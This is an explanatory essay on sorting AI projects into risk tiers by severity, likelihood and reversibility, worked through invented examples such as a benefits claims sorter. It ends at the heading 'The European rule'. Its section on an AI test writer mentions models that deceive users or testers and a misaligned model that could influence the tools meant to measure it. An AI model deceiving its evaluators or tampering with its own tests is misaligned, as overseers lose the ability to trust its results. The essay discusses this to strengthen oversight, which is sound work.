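# Risk Tiers for AI Projects: Severity, Reversibility and Staged Deployment

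## What a risk tier is and what it is for

A risk tier is a category of AI projects that an organisation defines in advance, with fixed requirements for testing, approval and oversight. A project in the lowest tier might need a short form and a manager's signature. One in the highest might need months of testing, an outside review and a named person with the authority to switch the system off. Other fields have long worked this way. Engineers, for example, classify dams by the damage a collapse would cause downstream.

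The main reason for having tiers is that there are too many uses of AI to review each one closely. In 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times the number for 2023, according to the Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these, about one in eight, as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential outcome. Since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly call for AI expertise. Job adverts are a poor measure of who can review an AI system, since lawyers and auditors can do part of the work. Still, no plausible number of reviewers could give all 3,600 uses the attention that a diagnostic system in a veterans' hospital ought to get.

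It makes little sense to give every AI project equal attention. A bad meeting summary wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, but somebody whose benefit is wrongly delayed can lose their home. In its voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US standards institute NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. It advises organisations to keep their most thorough process for their highest risks. NIST is now revising the guide.

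### The basic terms

An AI project is a planned use of an AI system for a purpose, together with its data, its users and the powers people give it. Examples in the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) range from integrating a commercial product to building a model in-house. The same model can be used in many projects with very different stakes.

A failure is any case where the system does something it should not do, or does not do something people rely on it to do. Harm is the damage a failure causes to people, organisations or the environment. Severity is how much harm a failure does, counting both how badly it hurts each person and how many people it affects. Likelihood is the probability that the failure happens over a stated period or number of uses, because "a 1% chance" means little without "per year" or "per claim".

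"Risk" has two common senses. In the UK toolkit, a risk is a possible future event that affects an organisation's objectives. For NIST, it is a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. The NIST sense leads to expected harm, which is the harm *h* of each possible failure times its probability *p*, summed over all possible failures.

Expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

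Suppose a project has a 10% chance per year of an error that costs £1,000, and a 0.1% chance of one that costs £1 million. The expected harm is £100 plus £1,000, or £1,100 a year, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the second error, which will probably never happen. That error is the project's worst realistic failure if there is a plausible causal path to it, given what the system can do and what it has access to.

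Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo a failure's effects. A colleague can correct a wrong date in a summary in seconds, but nobody can fully recall a leaked medical record. Restoring an earlier version of the software, called rollback, prevents some new errors but does not correct errors that have already occurred.

Experts disagree about which of these notions a tier should be based on. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a specialist meeting convened by an Oxford research group, defines tiers by expected harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies classify each use by its type of risk, the sensitivity of its sector and the reversibility of its errors.

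Risk tiers sort projects relative to one another, while staged deployment divides the rollout of a single project into stages. At each new stage, the organisation gives the system more users, more powers or higher stakes, but only if the evidence from the previous stage supports it. The test between two stages is called a gate.

### Three projects

Three invented projects make these terms concrete.

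The notes tool turns recordings of routine team meetings into one-page summaries and sends them to the people who attended. It can do nothing else. The worst realistic failure is that a summary gives a task to the wrong person and somebody loses an afternoon. Anyone who attended can spot the mistake, and the organisation keeps the recordings for a month, so people can settle any disagreement by checking them. This is a low-stakes project, meaning one whose worst realistic failure is minor and can be undone. It is low-stakes because the tool's use is so limited. If the organisation lets the tool summarise disciplinary hearings or email clients, it becomes a different project with a different worst failure.

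The claims sorter is a model in a benefits office that reads each new claim and puts it in one of three queues: quick payment, ordinary handling or a fraud check. An officer signs every decision. Such a project is plausible, as Brookings counts 17 AI uses at the US Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. The realistic bad case is that the model picks up a pattern from old decisions and sends a group of honest claimants, such as people who have moved house often, to the fraud queue, where they wait for months without income. The office can pay the arrears later, but it can't give back a flat that a claimant lost while waiting.

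Before an AI company releases a new model, it wants to know whether the model will deceive its users or sabotage their work. A second AI, the test writer, invents situations in which the new model might misbehave, plays the part of the user and scores the responses. A dozen researchers use the test writer, and members of the public never interact with it. Everything runs in a sealed computing environment, and the output is a report.

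### From description to review

Schemes use different scales and labels, but all follow much the same order. Someone describes the project, identifies how it could fail, rates those failures, assigns a tier, applies that tier's requirements and later reviews the result.

"Sorts claims" is far too brief a description of the claims sorter. The description also needs to include whether the officer sees the model's label before deciding, whether the model can put a hold on a payment, and how many claims it handles in a week. Each of these details changes which failures are possible and how many people they would affect.

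The next step is to identify possible failures. The UK Government advises a team of mixed expertise to list as many scenarios as it can, however unlikely they seem. To check such a list, Caputo and colleagues recommend tracing the causal path from the system's characteristics to the harm. In the benefits office, that path runs from skewed past decisions to a skewed queue, then to a delayed payment and missed rent.

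The team then rates each failure for severity, likelihood and reversibility. Official toolkits turn these ratings into scores, as do some private schemes, such as the twelve-dimension rubric for AI agents proposed in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026). Likelihood tends to be the least reliable rating, because a new system has little history on which to base an estimate. When a numerical estimate would have unacceptably large error bars, Caputo and colleagues recommend using a set of representative scenarios instead.

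Assigning a tier requires cutoffs, and no formula supplies them. NIST declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The UK Government wants departmental boards to sign off their own "risk appetite" and describes this as the hardest part of any such exercise. Small changes in wording can move a project to a different tier. Between 2024 and 2025 the US government narrowed its top category from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that forms the principal basis for the outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies then downgraded, more than half of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A benefits office could say the same of the claims sorter, since an officer signs everything, even if the officers almost never overrule its sorting.

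Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach requirements to a tier. A regulator can mandate a fixed list of safeguards, or it can limit the remaining risk and let the developer choose how to meet that limit. A limit leaves room for cheaper solutions, but it only works if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk, and methods for measuring this in AI are still immature. A fixed list is cruder but easier to check.

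A tier is only a label if it triggers no visible work, and this is also the step where tiering most obviously fails in practice. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses US agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. The agencies may have safeguards they didn't document, and they compile the inventories behind this figure themselves, with uneven care.

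Risk tiers need review because both systems and circumstances change. Xavier proposes quarterly or half-yearly reviews, plus "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten controls when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. The UK Government suggests reassessing after model updates and after alpha and beta releases, the early versions that a team tries out before a full launch.

### Tier and verdict

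A risk tier sets how much care a project needs. The verdict, which is the decision on whether the project should go ahead, is separate and depends on what that care reveals. The claims sorter could deserve approval despite being in a high tier, if testing finds no skew and honest claimants get their money sooner. Even in the lowest tier, the notes tool could deserve refusal because nobody reads its summaries.

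A risk tier is easily confused with a verdict on whether a project should go ahead. Caputo and colleagues sketch a scale of "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and the labels at both ends are really verdicts. Treating the top tier as a verdict makes some sense. They hold that nobody should deploy a system if no safeguard can bring its risk down to an acceptable level, and NIST likewise wants development and deployment to cease where catastrophic risks are present. Below the top tier, the confusion is harmful. Staff who expect a high tier to mean refusal have an incentive to argue for a lower one, and those who treat a low tier as approval don't ask whether the project is worth doing.

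Benefits also belong with the verdict. Caputo and colleagues want organisations to weigh benefits once the harms are clear, though they concede that nobody can yet measure benefits well enough for a proper comparison. They also say a system's benefits could outweigh the need for safeguards. That seems backwards as a rule for tiers, because a very useful claims sorter handles more claims and its errors reach more people, which is a reason to test it more thoroughly.

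Caputo and colleagues allow a safeguard to move a system into a lower tier, but that tier may not require the safeguard. Suppose the claims sorter drops a tier because an officer rereads every fraud flag. If the lower tier does not require rereading, a later manager can cancel it to save money without breaking any rule. An organisation can avoid this by rating projects before safeguards are counted, or by writing the safeguard into the project's description, so that removing it creates a new project that needs a new rating. Either way, the verdict depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

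### Why the test writer is safety-relevant

A project is safety-relevant if its failure could cause serious harm or weaken a protection against it. The claims sorter qualifies because its failure could cause serious harm. The test writer qualifies because its failure could weaken a protection, which a quick assessment could easily miss. NIST suggests that systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data may call for lower priority at first, and the test writer comes close to that description. But NIST also cautions that such systems "can have downstream safety or social implications".

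An oversight by the test writer can lead to harm in a few steps, even though the test writer does nothing harmful itself. If it doesn't think of the situation in which the new model would deceive someone, the model passes the test. The company then releases the model to millions of people, and some of them run into that situation by accident.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has long sorted software tools into classes. As the certification company UL (2024) summarises it, a plain text editor belongs to class T1 because its output cannot contribute to the running code. Tools that support testing belong to class T2 because they cannot directly create an error in the product, but their own errors "can fail to reveal defects". Aviation has a similar rule. According to Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, how much scrutiny a tool needs depends both on what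 an error in the tool could do and on how critical the software under test is. By that logic, the stakes for the test writer depend on the models it examines. A tool that wrote tests for the spelling in meeting summaries would be low-stakes.

Real systems already do the test writer's job. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a tool that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, invents scenarios meant to draw it out, plays them through with the model under test and scores the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute has used a related tool, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, and the tool told the altered models from the normal ones for nine of them. (The tenth was self-promotion, which the normal model turned out to show just as much.)

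Despite that good result, a further experiment shows how a test can miss a trait. The team kept the scenarios and the scoring model fixed and changed only the AI that played the user. For a trait called "increasing pep", the altered and normal models' scores differed by about six points on a ten-point scale in most versions of the test, but by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user. The trait was harmless, and the researchers knew it was there because they had planted it. A company testing a new model doesn't know in advance which traits it has, so it can't tell from a reassuring result alone whether the model is safe or the test is weak.

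Tests that people wrote have gaps as well. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) collected 56 claims about safe behaviour from the published safety reports for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged that prompts could test 29 of them. The 97 prompts it drew from an established benchmark tested only 17 of those 29. Both models refused more than 95% of the prompts and so looked very safe, although 12 testable claims went untested.

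An AI that writes tests may share the blind spots of the model it tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar point that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* cites Anthropic's admission that it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. Anthropic itself acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

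How much this matters depends on what other checks the new model goes through before release. If the company adds the test writer to a full programme of human testing, a miss leaves it no worse off than before. But the test writer may be the only protection if the company cuts human testing because the automated reports look thorough. Cutting human testing saves money, so a prudent organisation would assign the tier with that possibility in mind.

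### Two questions

An organisation that runs all three projects faces two questions. One is how to sort the projects into tiers, which includes deciding which facts about a project should determine its tier, who should judge those facts, and what should happen when the judgement turns out to be wrong.

The other question is which project to start with. Suppose the organisation has a new method, perhaps a way for one AI to check another's work, and wants to learn whether it can be trusted. It could try the method first on the notes tool, where mistakes do little harm, or on the test writer, where success would matter most. The usual advice is to start with the first. Whether that advice is sound depends largely on transfer, the extent to which results from one project hold in another.

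## Severity and the worst realistic failure

Severity is the natural first criterion for sorting projects, because a team can often judge how bad a failure would be long before it knows how often the system fails. The organisation also needs a shared scale to compare projects, so that two teams who write "serious" on a form mean roughly the same thing.

### A scale from military engineering

AI researchers have borrowed a severity scale from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers use the scale to rate hazards in aircraft, weapons and other equipment. A hazard belongs in the highest category whose threshold it meets in any column.

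| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
| 3 Marginal | Harm that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
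| 4 Negligible | Harm that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

The standard has had one amendment, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as the current version. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) reports that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm that extends to the essential services civilians depend on, but none of the edits it lists changes the four categories. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, and that an edition F will follow if the group recommends it and its superiors approve.

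A great strength of such a scale is its concrete thresholds. Two engineers can independently classify a broken wrist and a week off work as Marginal. At the upper end, however, the scale puts one death and a thousand deaths in the same category. This makes little difference for a vehicle's brakes, since either outcome justifies the closest scrutiny, but it is a weakness when assessing a technology that could do harm on a much larger scale.

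Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) built a six-level scale for that larger range in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The lowest level, "marginal but non-trivial", starts at about $10 million of damage, and the highest is a global catastrophe. The military scale groups all damage above about $10 million together. Most of a benefits office's projects would fall below the lowest level of the six-level scale, so an organisation has to choose a scale that fits the harms it could cause.

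### Rights, dignity and small harms

The military scale works badly for the claims sorter. Honest claimants may wait for months in the fraud queue, but nobody goes to hospital, and the office eventually pays the arrears. An assessor who rates the harm to each claimant separately would have to call it Negligible, the same rating as a bruise. An eviction counts only as a financial loss. The scale also has no column for the harm of having the state treat you as a suspected cheat, which happens even to a claimant who gets paid the next morning.

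This kind of failure happened in the Dutch welfare case, in which a risk prediction system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *AI Harmonics* and count the unequal treatment as a separate harm from the money the families lost.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) keeps four levels but expands Critical to include any discrimination "that may result in mental or physical harm", as well as consequential errors that affect many individuals. Under that wording, the same claims sorter failure moves from the bottom category to the second-highest.

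Other severity scales have more columns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a five-level scale with ten columns, including differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Extra columns help only if their thresholds are sensible, and some of these are debatable. The lowest level, also called Negligible, includes "noticeable bias" and financial losses of up to $10,000. A skewed fraud queue could be rated Negligible on both measures. It would clearly rate higher only in the civil rights column, where Negligible covers nothing worse than "minor inconveniences". This is a good reason to base the overall rating on the worst column.

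*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standardised severity scales across different kinds of harm, "to the extent possible". The qualification is needed because measurement cannot establish how large a privacy breach must be to be as bad as a broken leg. Somebody has to make that judgement, and whoever writes the scale has usually made it already. Caputo and colleagues go further and describe damage to fundamental rights as seemingly "inherently qualitative".

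A separate difficulty is that small harms add up when they are spread over many people. Suppose a government chatbot gives out a wrong phone number and a million people each lose ten minutes. Each person's loss is trivial, but together they lose about 167,000 hours, worth £2.5 million at £15 an hour, which is enough for Critical on the military scale. Wisakanto and colleagues call this accumulation. They also warn of correlation, where a system causes harm that no accuracy test would reveal because it makes the same kind of decision for a great many people. For example, a model with a skew in how it treats people who move house affects every claim in the country, while an officer with the same bias affects only one caseload.

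Adding up the losses can also mislead. It can make a million ten-minute delays count as much as a hundred families losing £25,000 each, which few people would accept. It is safer to record how badly a failure hurts each person separately from how many people it hurts, at least until the organisation has to choose a tier. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) does roughly this, with one five-point score for the intensity of a harm and another for how much of society it could affect.

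### Which failure to rate

A scale rates one failure at a time, but a project can fail in many ways. Suppose the claims sorter makes 1,000 errors in a year. Of these, 940 delay a payment by one day, 50 by two weeks and ten by four months. The most likely failure is a one-day delay, and the average delay is just under three days, a length no claimant experienced. A tier based on either figure would not account for the ten people who went four months without income, or for the possibility that there could be 2,000 of them next year.

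The other extreme is the worst conceivable failure, in which the model sends every claimant to the fraud queue, every officer signs, nobody looks at the weekly totals, and the emergency payment system breaks down in the same month. People can imagine a fatal failure for any project, so the worst conceivable failure is useless for telling projects apart.

The worst realistic failure is less extreme than that, because it needs a plausible causal path. British emergency planners have long used a similar idea, the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The UK Health Security Agency stresses that such a scenario is not a prediction of the most likely outcome. For a pandemic from an unknown germ, the planners assume that half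 the population falls ill. They accept that the true share could be higher or lower, but they need a figure to plan hospital capacity.

The register's ordinary scale is for sudden events such as floods. The government uses a separate method to assess "chronic" risks, which build up slowly and include the evolving impact of AI. A team that looks only for a dramatic incident could overlook a system that does a little damage every day.

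### How to find it

The first step is to list what the system can do and what it can access. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its affordances, which are what its surroundings let it use, such as tools, access rights, speed and money. Affordances are usually easier to list, because an administrator can look up the system's permissions. The list should also include the people who rely on the output, since a system that can only write reports still affects what its readers do.

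Next, the team traces causal paths from the system to harm. It can work forwards from each power, repeatedly asking what would happen next, or backwards from each serious harm on the scale, asking what would have to go wrong first. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both. Working backwards is more tedious, but it can reveal paths that begin with an ordinary feature nobody thought worth discussing.

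The team then assumes that one safeguard fails, repeats this for each safeguard in turn, and keeps the worst result. Nuclear engineers apply a similar rule when they design a reactor's safety systems to work even if any single component breaks. The assumption matters more in an office, where safeguards tend to be people, because their failures can be harder to notice than a broken valve that sets off an alarm. An officer who has stopped reading files before signing them looks much the same as one who still reads them.

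Finally, the team drops any path that still needs several independent improbable events. If two events each have a 1% chance and are independent, they coincide 1 time in 10,000. If they share a cause, they may coincide almost 1 time in 100. Suppose the benefits office relies on both the model's confidence score and the officer's judgement to catch errors. If officers look closely only when the score is low, an error with a high score gets past both.

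A team should also judge whether a failure is improbable over the whole life of the project. If an error has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on each claim, an office that handles 200,000 claims a year should expect it about twice a year. The team should not treat events that an attacker could cause as independent accidents, because an attacker can arrange for several unlikely things to happen together.

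People who want to launch a project are poorly placed to judge which paths are far-fetched. Outside experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the government's scenarios for the national register. An organisation could get some of the same benefit by having someone from another team review the list of dropped paths and the reason for dropping each.

### The three projects

The main way the notes tool could cause harm is by assigning a task to the wrong person. Even if the usual safeguard fails and nobody who attended reads the summary carefully, the result is a lost afternoon or a missed minor deadline. A fault in the address list is more alarming because it could send a summary to the wrong colleagues. The team can reasonably drop that path, since serious damage would also require someone to have revealed something sensitive in a routine meeting, the tool to include it in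 a one-page summary, and a recipient to misuse it.

The claims sorter's obvious safeguard is the officer's signature. If the team assumes that officers sign whatever the model suggests, nothing else unlikely has to happen for skewed past decisions to lead to an eviction, since skewed records are common and many tenants have no savings. Suppose 2% of the 200,000 yearly claims come from people who have moved often, and the model flags half of those. In the worst realistic failure, 2,000 honest claimants wait months and some lose their homes.

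A failure that affected everybody would probably do less damage than one that affected a few people. If a faulty update sent every claim to the fraud queue, the queue would overflow within hours and somebody would stop the system, but a skew that affects one claimant in a hundred could continue for a year. The worst realistic failure is often of this kind, because it can ruin lives without being noticed.

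The test writer could cause harm through its report if the new model has a dangerous trait and both the test writer and the company's other tests miss it. Most of this sequence remains after the last step of the procedure, although it looks like a string of unlikely events. The team has to assume one safeguard failure, which here is the failure of the other tests. A miss by the test writer isn't improbable, given how much the scores for one planted trait in the Bloom experiment depended on which AI played the user. The company can't treat a dangerous trait as improbable either, because it runs the tests to find out whether there is one. The events also aren't independent, since a model that is good at deceiving people may also be good at deceiving a tester. The severity of the worst realistic failure therefore depends on what the new model could do to its users, which may be very serious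 if the model is capable.

### The dispute over likelihood

This procedure uses likelihood only to exclude far-fetched paths. Likelihood plays a much larger role in Caputo and colleagues' memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which bases tiers on expected harm and so needs a probability for every rating. For illustration, they suggest that society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance.

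They prefer numerical estimates and use scenarios only where the numbers are too uncertain. A system that could bring about a whole scenario would go in the top tier, and one that could bring about only part of it would go lower. They treat tests of a model's capabilities as a last resort, although AI companies mostly rely on such tests today.

Caputo and colleagues make a good case for numerical estimates. A capability test can show that a model can break into a computer, but not how much damage to expect once real criminals have access to the model. It can also miss dangers when a model's abilities are uneven, and it establishes only the minimum the model can do. A numerical estimate can show whether a safeguard makes failures rarer or milder, and by how much. They think this could work soonest in cybersecurity. Organisations already report attacks, and AI will probably help criminals break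 into weak systems before strong ones, so evidence should arrive while the harm is still small.

A new method has no failure record of this kind. In the memo's illustration, the limit for serious harm lies between 1% and 5%, and ruling out even a 1% chance of failure per run, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Engineers can sometimes estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts instead. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, this works for a power grid, which is made of generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto, who also worked on the Oxford memo, and her colleagues therefore recommend that assessors estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This avoids the false precision of an exact guess, but a band that wide can span two or three tiers,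 and the team that wants to launch the system often chooses where in the band to settle.

A severity-first tier is based on the worst realistic failure, not on an estimate of how often it will happen. An outsider can check much of the reasoning because it relies on facts, such as whether a system can stop a payment. Rating severity still requires judgement. Vei and colleagues report that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information. But a severity-first tier avoids the further uncertainty of guessing how likely a failure is.

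Vei and colleagues conclude that assessors should rank harms instead of scoring them precisely. If that is right, expected harm has a further problem, because nobody can multiply a rank by a probability. "A 2% chance of Critical" is clear, but assessors can't turn it into a single figure until someone decides how many times worse Critical is than Marginal.

Defenders of expected harm reply that if likelihood doesn't count, nearly every project ends up in the top tier, which is then no use for deciding where to look first. For example, a meeting summary could leave out a colleague's nut allergy, and the colleague could die at the team lunch. The severity-first approach can exclude this path as far-fetched, because it also requires that nobody at the meeting notices the omission and that the caterer doesn't ask about allergies. But excluding far-fetched paths still takes a judgement of probability,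 though a much coarser one. Deciding whether a path is plausible is easier than deciding whether its chance is 1% or 5%.

Even with that filter, the reply has some force. An AI agent with access to email, files and a company bank account has a severe worst realistic failure almost regardless of its job, so an organisation with many such agents would have a crowded top tier. Some of that crowding is useful, because it gives teams a reason to remove powers their agents don't need, such as the ability to pay invoices when an agent only has to read them. But under a pure severity-first system, a team that spends a year making a severe failure ten times rarer stays in the same tier. The organisation has to recognise that work in the verdict, when it considers the remaining risk.

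### Two projects in opposite order

Suppose the benefits office is considering two more projects, each of which can fail in only one way. One is an appointment scheduler of a kind that other offices have used for years. Its worst realistic failure would cost £50,000 in wasted visits, and the chance is 90% per year. The other uses a new method to stop payments automatically when it detects fraud. Its worst realistic failure would cost £5 million, and the team guesses that the chance is 0.2% per year.

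| Project | Worst realistic failure | Chance per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduler | £50,000 | 90% | £45,000 |
| Payment stopper | £5 million | 0.2% | £10,000 |

The scheduler's expected harm is four and a half times the payment stopper's, so ranking by expected harm puts the scheduler in the higher tier. Ranking by severity reverses the order, because the payment stopper's failure is a hundred times worse.

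The scheduler's 90% comes from experience, while the payment stopper's 0.2% is the team's guess. If the true chance is above 0.9% a year, four and a half times the guess, the expected-harm ranking is wrong and the payment stopper has the higher expected harm as well. Nobody can know whether the guess is that much too low, because the method is new.

The failure rate would deserve real weight if the payment stopper were an old method with a long record. If a hundred offices had used it for 20 years and had four such failures between them, the rate would be four in 2,000 office-years, or 0.2% a year per office. Considering severity alone would then mean spending reviewers' time on a rare failure while the scheduler wasted £45,000 a year.

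Caputo and colleagues propose a provision that brings the two approaches closer together. Tiers would include safety buffers, larger where measurement error is larger, so that the error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier. If the guess for the payment stopper could be wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious assessor would use 2% instead of 0.2%. Its expected harm then rises to £100,000 a year, more than twice the scheduler's, and both approaches put it first. It therefore makes sense to start a new method in the tier that severity suggests and to let likelihood lower it only as a record builds up. Caputo and colleagues would also demand stronger proof before anyone shrinks the buffer in a higher tier, which puts the burden on the team that wants the lower rating.

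## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and how fast

Two failures that look equally severe on the day they happen can differ greatly in the harm they have done a few months later. Suppose the payment stopper wrongly blocks £5 million of benefits on a Monday. If the office releases the money on Tuesday, most of the claimants will have spent a night worrying, but if it waits until spring, some will have lost their homes. To tell these cases apart, a team has to ask what could be undone, who could do it and how soon they would start.

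### Four things that can be reversible

Somebody who calls an AI project "reversible" might mean that it is possible to undo the system's actions, its deployment, its effects on people, or the organisation's decision to adopt it. A project can be reversible in one of these senses but not the others.

An action is one thing the system does, such as deleting a file or putting a claim in a queue. The claims sorter's actions are easy to reverse, since an officer can move a claim out of the fraud queue in seconds. An email sent by an agent is harder to reverse, because the recipient may already have read it.

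A deployed system is reversible if the organisation can switch it off or roll it back to an earlier version. This kind of reversibility is often the easiest to arrange, because the organisation controls the software and can rehearse the procedure.

The organisation has less control over effects on people. A claimant who moved into a hostel while waiting for money is still there after the office has rolled the model back. Some people affected, such as a child who had to change schools, may never have dealt with the system.

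The decision to adopt a system is reversible if the organisation could go back to working without it. This tends to become harder without anybody choosing it. After three years with the claims sorter, the office may have reassigned everyone who used to sort claims by hand, and switching the model off would leave 200,000 claims a year unsorted. Psychology also makes reversal harder. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) discusses an opinion in which Judge Stephen Breyer explained why a court might halt a project until officials have studied its environmental effects. Breyer pointed to an instinct not to tear projects down once they are built. An office that wants to keep its choice open has to keep paying some people who can sort claims by hand, even in years when the model works well.

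### Restoring and compensating

Restoring means giving back what somebody lost, while compensating means giving them something else, usually money, because what they lost is gone. If the office owes a claimant £2,000 and pays it late with interest, it has restored the money. If it pays £5,000 to a family that lost its flat, it has compensated them, but they don't get the flat back.

Organisations have a motive to blur restoration and compensation, because almost any harm looks reversible to somebody willing to pay for it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can bring back the earlier state or if the available remedy isn't enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. The benefits office is one such outsider. It can look up what it paid, but only the family knows whether £5,000 made up for the flat. An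 assessor should therefore record separately what the organisation could restore and what it could only compensate for.

### Detection and repair

An error that people could easily undo still does harm for as long as nobody notices it. A simple formula shows how the harm builds up:

Total harm = *h* × (*d* + *r*) + *P*

Here *h* is the harm per day while the fault continues, *d* is the number of days until somebody notices the fault, *r* is the number of days from then until the repair, and *P* is the irreparable harm.

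Suppose a bad update makes the notes tool give one task a day to the wrong person, who loses an afternoon worth £60. A colleague complains after a day, and the IT team restores the old version a day later. The harm is £60 × 2, or £120, and *P* is zero. If everybody tolerates the fault for 30 days, the harm is £1,800, which is still minor. After that, the organisation starts to delete the recordings from the first faulty meetings, so people can no longer check them to settle a dispute.

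Suppose the claims sorter has the skew from the earlier example, which sends about 2,000 honest claimants a year to the fraud queue, or 5.5 a day. Each of them pays £400 in late fees and interest on borrowed money, so *h* is £2,200. Assume that nobody loses their home in the first 60 days of waiting, and that one in 50 of those who wait longer loses theirs.

| Project | Harm per day | Days until repair | Harm before repair | Permanent loss |
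|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes tool, early repair | £60 | 2 | £120 | None |
| Notes tool, late repair | £60 | 30 | £1,800 | None |
| Claims sorter, early repair | £2,200 | 30 | £66,000 | None |
| Claims sorter, late repair | £2,200 | 360 | £792,000 | 33 homes |

The figure of 33 homes comes from the 1,650 people the model flagged in the first 300 days, all of whom waited more than 60 days. The late repair takes twelve times as long as the early one, but the harm is more than twelve times as great, because *P* also grows with the delay. The fault is almost wholly reversible in its first month but not by the end of the year, although neither the model nor the software has changed.

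Detection time depends heavily on who can see the error. Anyone who attended a meeting can spot a mistake in its summary. A claimant sees only that the money is late, and can't tell whether the cause is a skewed model or a busy office. Finding the skew requires comparing waiting times across groups of claimants, which won't happen unless it is part of somebody's job. The test writer's errors are harder still to notice, because when it misses a problem, the report shows nothing wrong.

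Repair also takes longer than switching off the model. The office has to find everyone the model wrongly flagged, which is possible only if it kept a record of the model's labels. An organisation can shorten *r* a good deal by deciding before launch what to log and who will contact the people affected.

### What a useful definition has to add

One objection is that nothing is reversible, because time runs one way. Even the colleague who did the wrong task never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein raises this objection himself, noting that if somebody plays tennis instead of working, those hours are gone, and that a divorce doesn't change the fact that two people were married.

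He answers that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. If the description includes the exact moment the act happened, every act is irreversible by definition and the word is useless. Environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm mean a large change for the worse that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only with extreme difficulty, on a timescale that matters. All of these conditions are necessary. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but the harm is too small to justify special precautions.

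Sunstein also doubts that there is a clear line between the reversible and the irreversible. People can replant many lost forests, so the useful question is often how much it would cost to reverse the loss. On a risk form, it would therefore be better to ask how much of a person's earlier position the organisation could restore, by when and at whose expense, than to ask for a yes or no on whether the outcome is reversible. For the claims sorter, the organisation might answer "all of the arrears within a week, at our expense, and none of the lost tenancies".

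It is useful to record reversibility separately from severity because a team can often make a harm easier to undo, for example by keeping backups, without making it any milder while it lasts. Some schemes instead treat irreversible harm simply as harm that lasts, which makes it part of severity. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) weighted tests of bias in language models by the harm that bias could do. Their severe tier covers uses such as recruitment and medical advice, where bias can cause irreversible harm, and their moderate tier covers uses such as education, where they consider the consequences more reversible. The military severity scale also includes irreversibility in its ratings of environmental damage. Sunstein accepts that irreversibility often just makes a harm more serious.

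Sunstein thinks the idea adds something of its own in two situations: when decision-makers expect to know more later, so it is worth paying to keep their options open, and when money can't replace what is lost, such as a species or a friendship. People still make trade-offs about such things, but Sunstein argues that treating them as equivalent to a sum of money misdescribes what people lose. That is a good reason to leave the 33 homes in the table as homes. Converting them at £10,000 each would add £330,000 to the total, but a manager reading that total would no longer see that anybody had been evicted.

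Sunstein warns, however, that both sides of a decision may involve irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires investments that nobody can recover, and it may increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks. The benefits office faces this problem on a smaller scale. If the claims sorter would get money to most honest claimants sooner, some people will lose their homes during a year of extra testing because they are still waiting under the old system. Those people are harder to identify than the ones a skewed model would harm, and an assessor who looks only at the new system will leave them out.

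### The European rule

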